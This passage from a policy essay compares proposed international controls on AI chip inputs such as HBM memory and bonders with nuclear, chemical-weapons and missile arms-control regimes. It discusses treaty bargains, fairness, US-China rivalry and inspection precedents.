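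Hatz describes two bargains that researchers have proposed for AI. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", members would regulate their most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-members. The "NPT+" of Emery-Xu and colleagues would allow a limited number of states to have advanced AI, with agreed norms for its use and a way for other states to benefit. Both borrow the structure of nuclear agreements, but their appeal depends on what the other countries would receive.

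Memory itself could be part of the offer. It is scarce in China, where Reuters found that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers had raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory became more expensive. A guaranteed legal supply would be worth a great deal to these companies, perhaps enough for Beijing to consider inspections in return. The offer will lose value as CXMT improves, so the United States probably has more to trade now than it will in a few years.

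Most other countries don't make AI chips, so they have no use for loose memory stacks. They would want finished chips or access to someone else's. A treaty that banned the largest training runs could still let these countries run existing models for hospitals, schools and businesses, which is probably the closest equivalent to nuclear electricity.

A bargain can also fail because it looks unfair. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT has a similar weakness, since it let five states keep their weapons. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids the most obvious version of this problem by applying one training limit to every country, including the United States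 and China. But those two countries would initially make up the whole Executive Council, so other members would have to accept rules that two governments administered.

The NSG offers a modest precedent for fairness among members. According to its background paper, most members are major importers that can't supply all their own nuclear needs, and they must give the same assurances as any outside buyer. Chip supply is already similarly interdependent. South Korea sells memory, the Netherlands sells bonders and Taiwan sells packaging, but each buys much of what it needs from the others. Countries that expect to be customers as well as suppliers have an incentive to keep the conditions of supply reasonable.

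### Suppliers who are rivals

The Soviet Union helped found the NSG, and both Russia and China belong to it today. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and the guidelines didn't require either to give up anything of its own. American chip controls, by contrast, target China, which would have to be a leading member of any worthwhile treaty.

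According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of weapons. They think a similar basis for AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean and how restraint would benefit them.

The 2026 talks suggest a small movement in that direction. Axios reported that after a September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military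 decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found that no written statement after the talks included this.

These points concern how the two countries use AI, not who may buy memory or bonders. Both governments were still preparing tighter rules on supply, in the MATCH Act and China's draft export controls. The rivalry evidently doesn't prevent talks, but by December 2026 neither side had offered to relax a hardware control in exchange for inspection.

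Treaties between the superpowers are a better precedent here than the NSG, because each side limited itself and checked the other. Baker describes how the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let inspectors visit them. Under New START, a later treaty with Russia, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Inspectors at a memory plant could similarly count stacks and read serial numbers without seeing the settings on the bonders.

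These arrangements took decades to develop. The earliest treaties relied on satellites and other national intelligence, and on-site inspections came later, starting with intermediate-range missiles. IAEA safeguards also started small, with research and experimental reactors. Baker concludes that governments should set up a limited system for AI early, one they can extend when the political will exists. For packaging, this might mean that the main HBM producers first report their output and inspections come later.

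### Do chemical or missile controls fit better?

Chemical weapons are in some respects a closer match to AI chip packaging than nuclear weapons are, because their materials come from a large private industry that mostly makes harmless products. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry makes in fairly small amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a former chemical weapon now used to make plastics.

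The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, combines things that the nuclear system keeps apart. It contains the lists of chemicals, the quantities that companies must declare and the rules on trade, and its own inspectorate visits chemical plants. A factory has to declare a Schedule 3 chemical only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year. Members can't sell Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty, and they need an end-use certificate to sell them Schedule 3 chemicals. This is a good model for memory and bonders, because a treaty covering them would also need declaration thresholds, inspections and separate rules for non-members.

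The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a faster formal procedure for changing its lists. If its Executive Council recommends a change to the schedules, the change is approved unless a member objects within 90 days. But the members didn't add a chemical until 2019, after a Novichok nerve agent attack in England had exposed a gap in the lists, so a quick procedure doesn't guarantee quick decisions. The delay did less damage than it would in an AI treaty, because toxic chemicals change much more slowly than memory chips.

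The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, whether or not its schedules name it. An AI treaty could likewise include a general ban on undeclared production of memory for AI chips and use its lists only to decide what companies must report. A missing entry would then weaken inspections but would not make undeclared production legal.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of 35 countries founded in 1987, is useful for a narrower reason, because its members judge a complete rocket by what it can do. If a rocket can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, members should normally refuse to sell it, even to a buyer who wants to launch satellites. They have to consider how far the rocket could fly with a different load, so a maker can't avoid this rule by advertising a lighter load and a longer range.

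The same rule would improve a control on bonders, because running a bonder faster also makes it less accurate. A maker could rate a machine as accurate to 2 micrometres at 400 dies an hour, keeping it under a limit of 500 an hour, even if a buyer could run it faster with a slightly larger error. A trade-off rule would cover the machine if any setting met both the accuracy and speed limits.

The missile regime is also stricter about factories than about their products. Members may, on rare occasions, approve the sale of a large rocket, but the guidelines forbid supplying the facilities to produce one. A similar ban on supplying complete HBM stacking lines would be stricter than the unanimous approval an AI treaty might require, and it would be hard to reconcile with a bargain based on supply. The missile regime has no such bargain and no inspectors, and China isn't a member.
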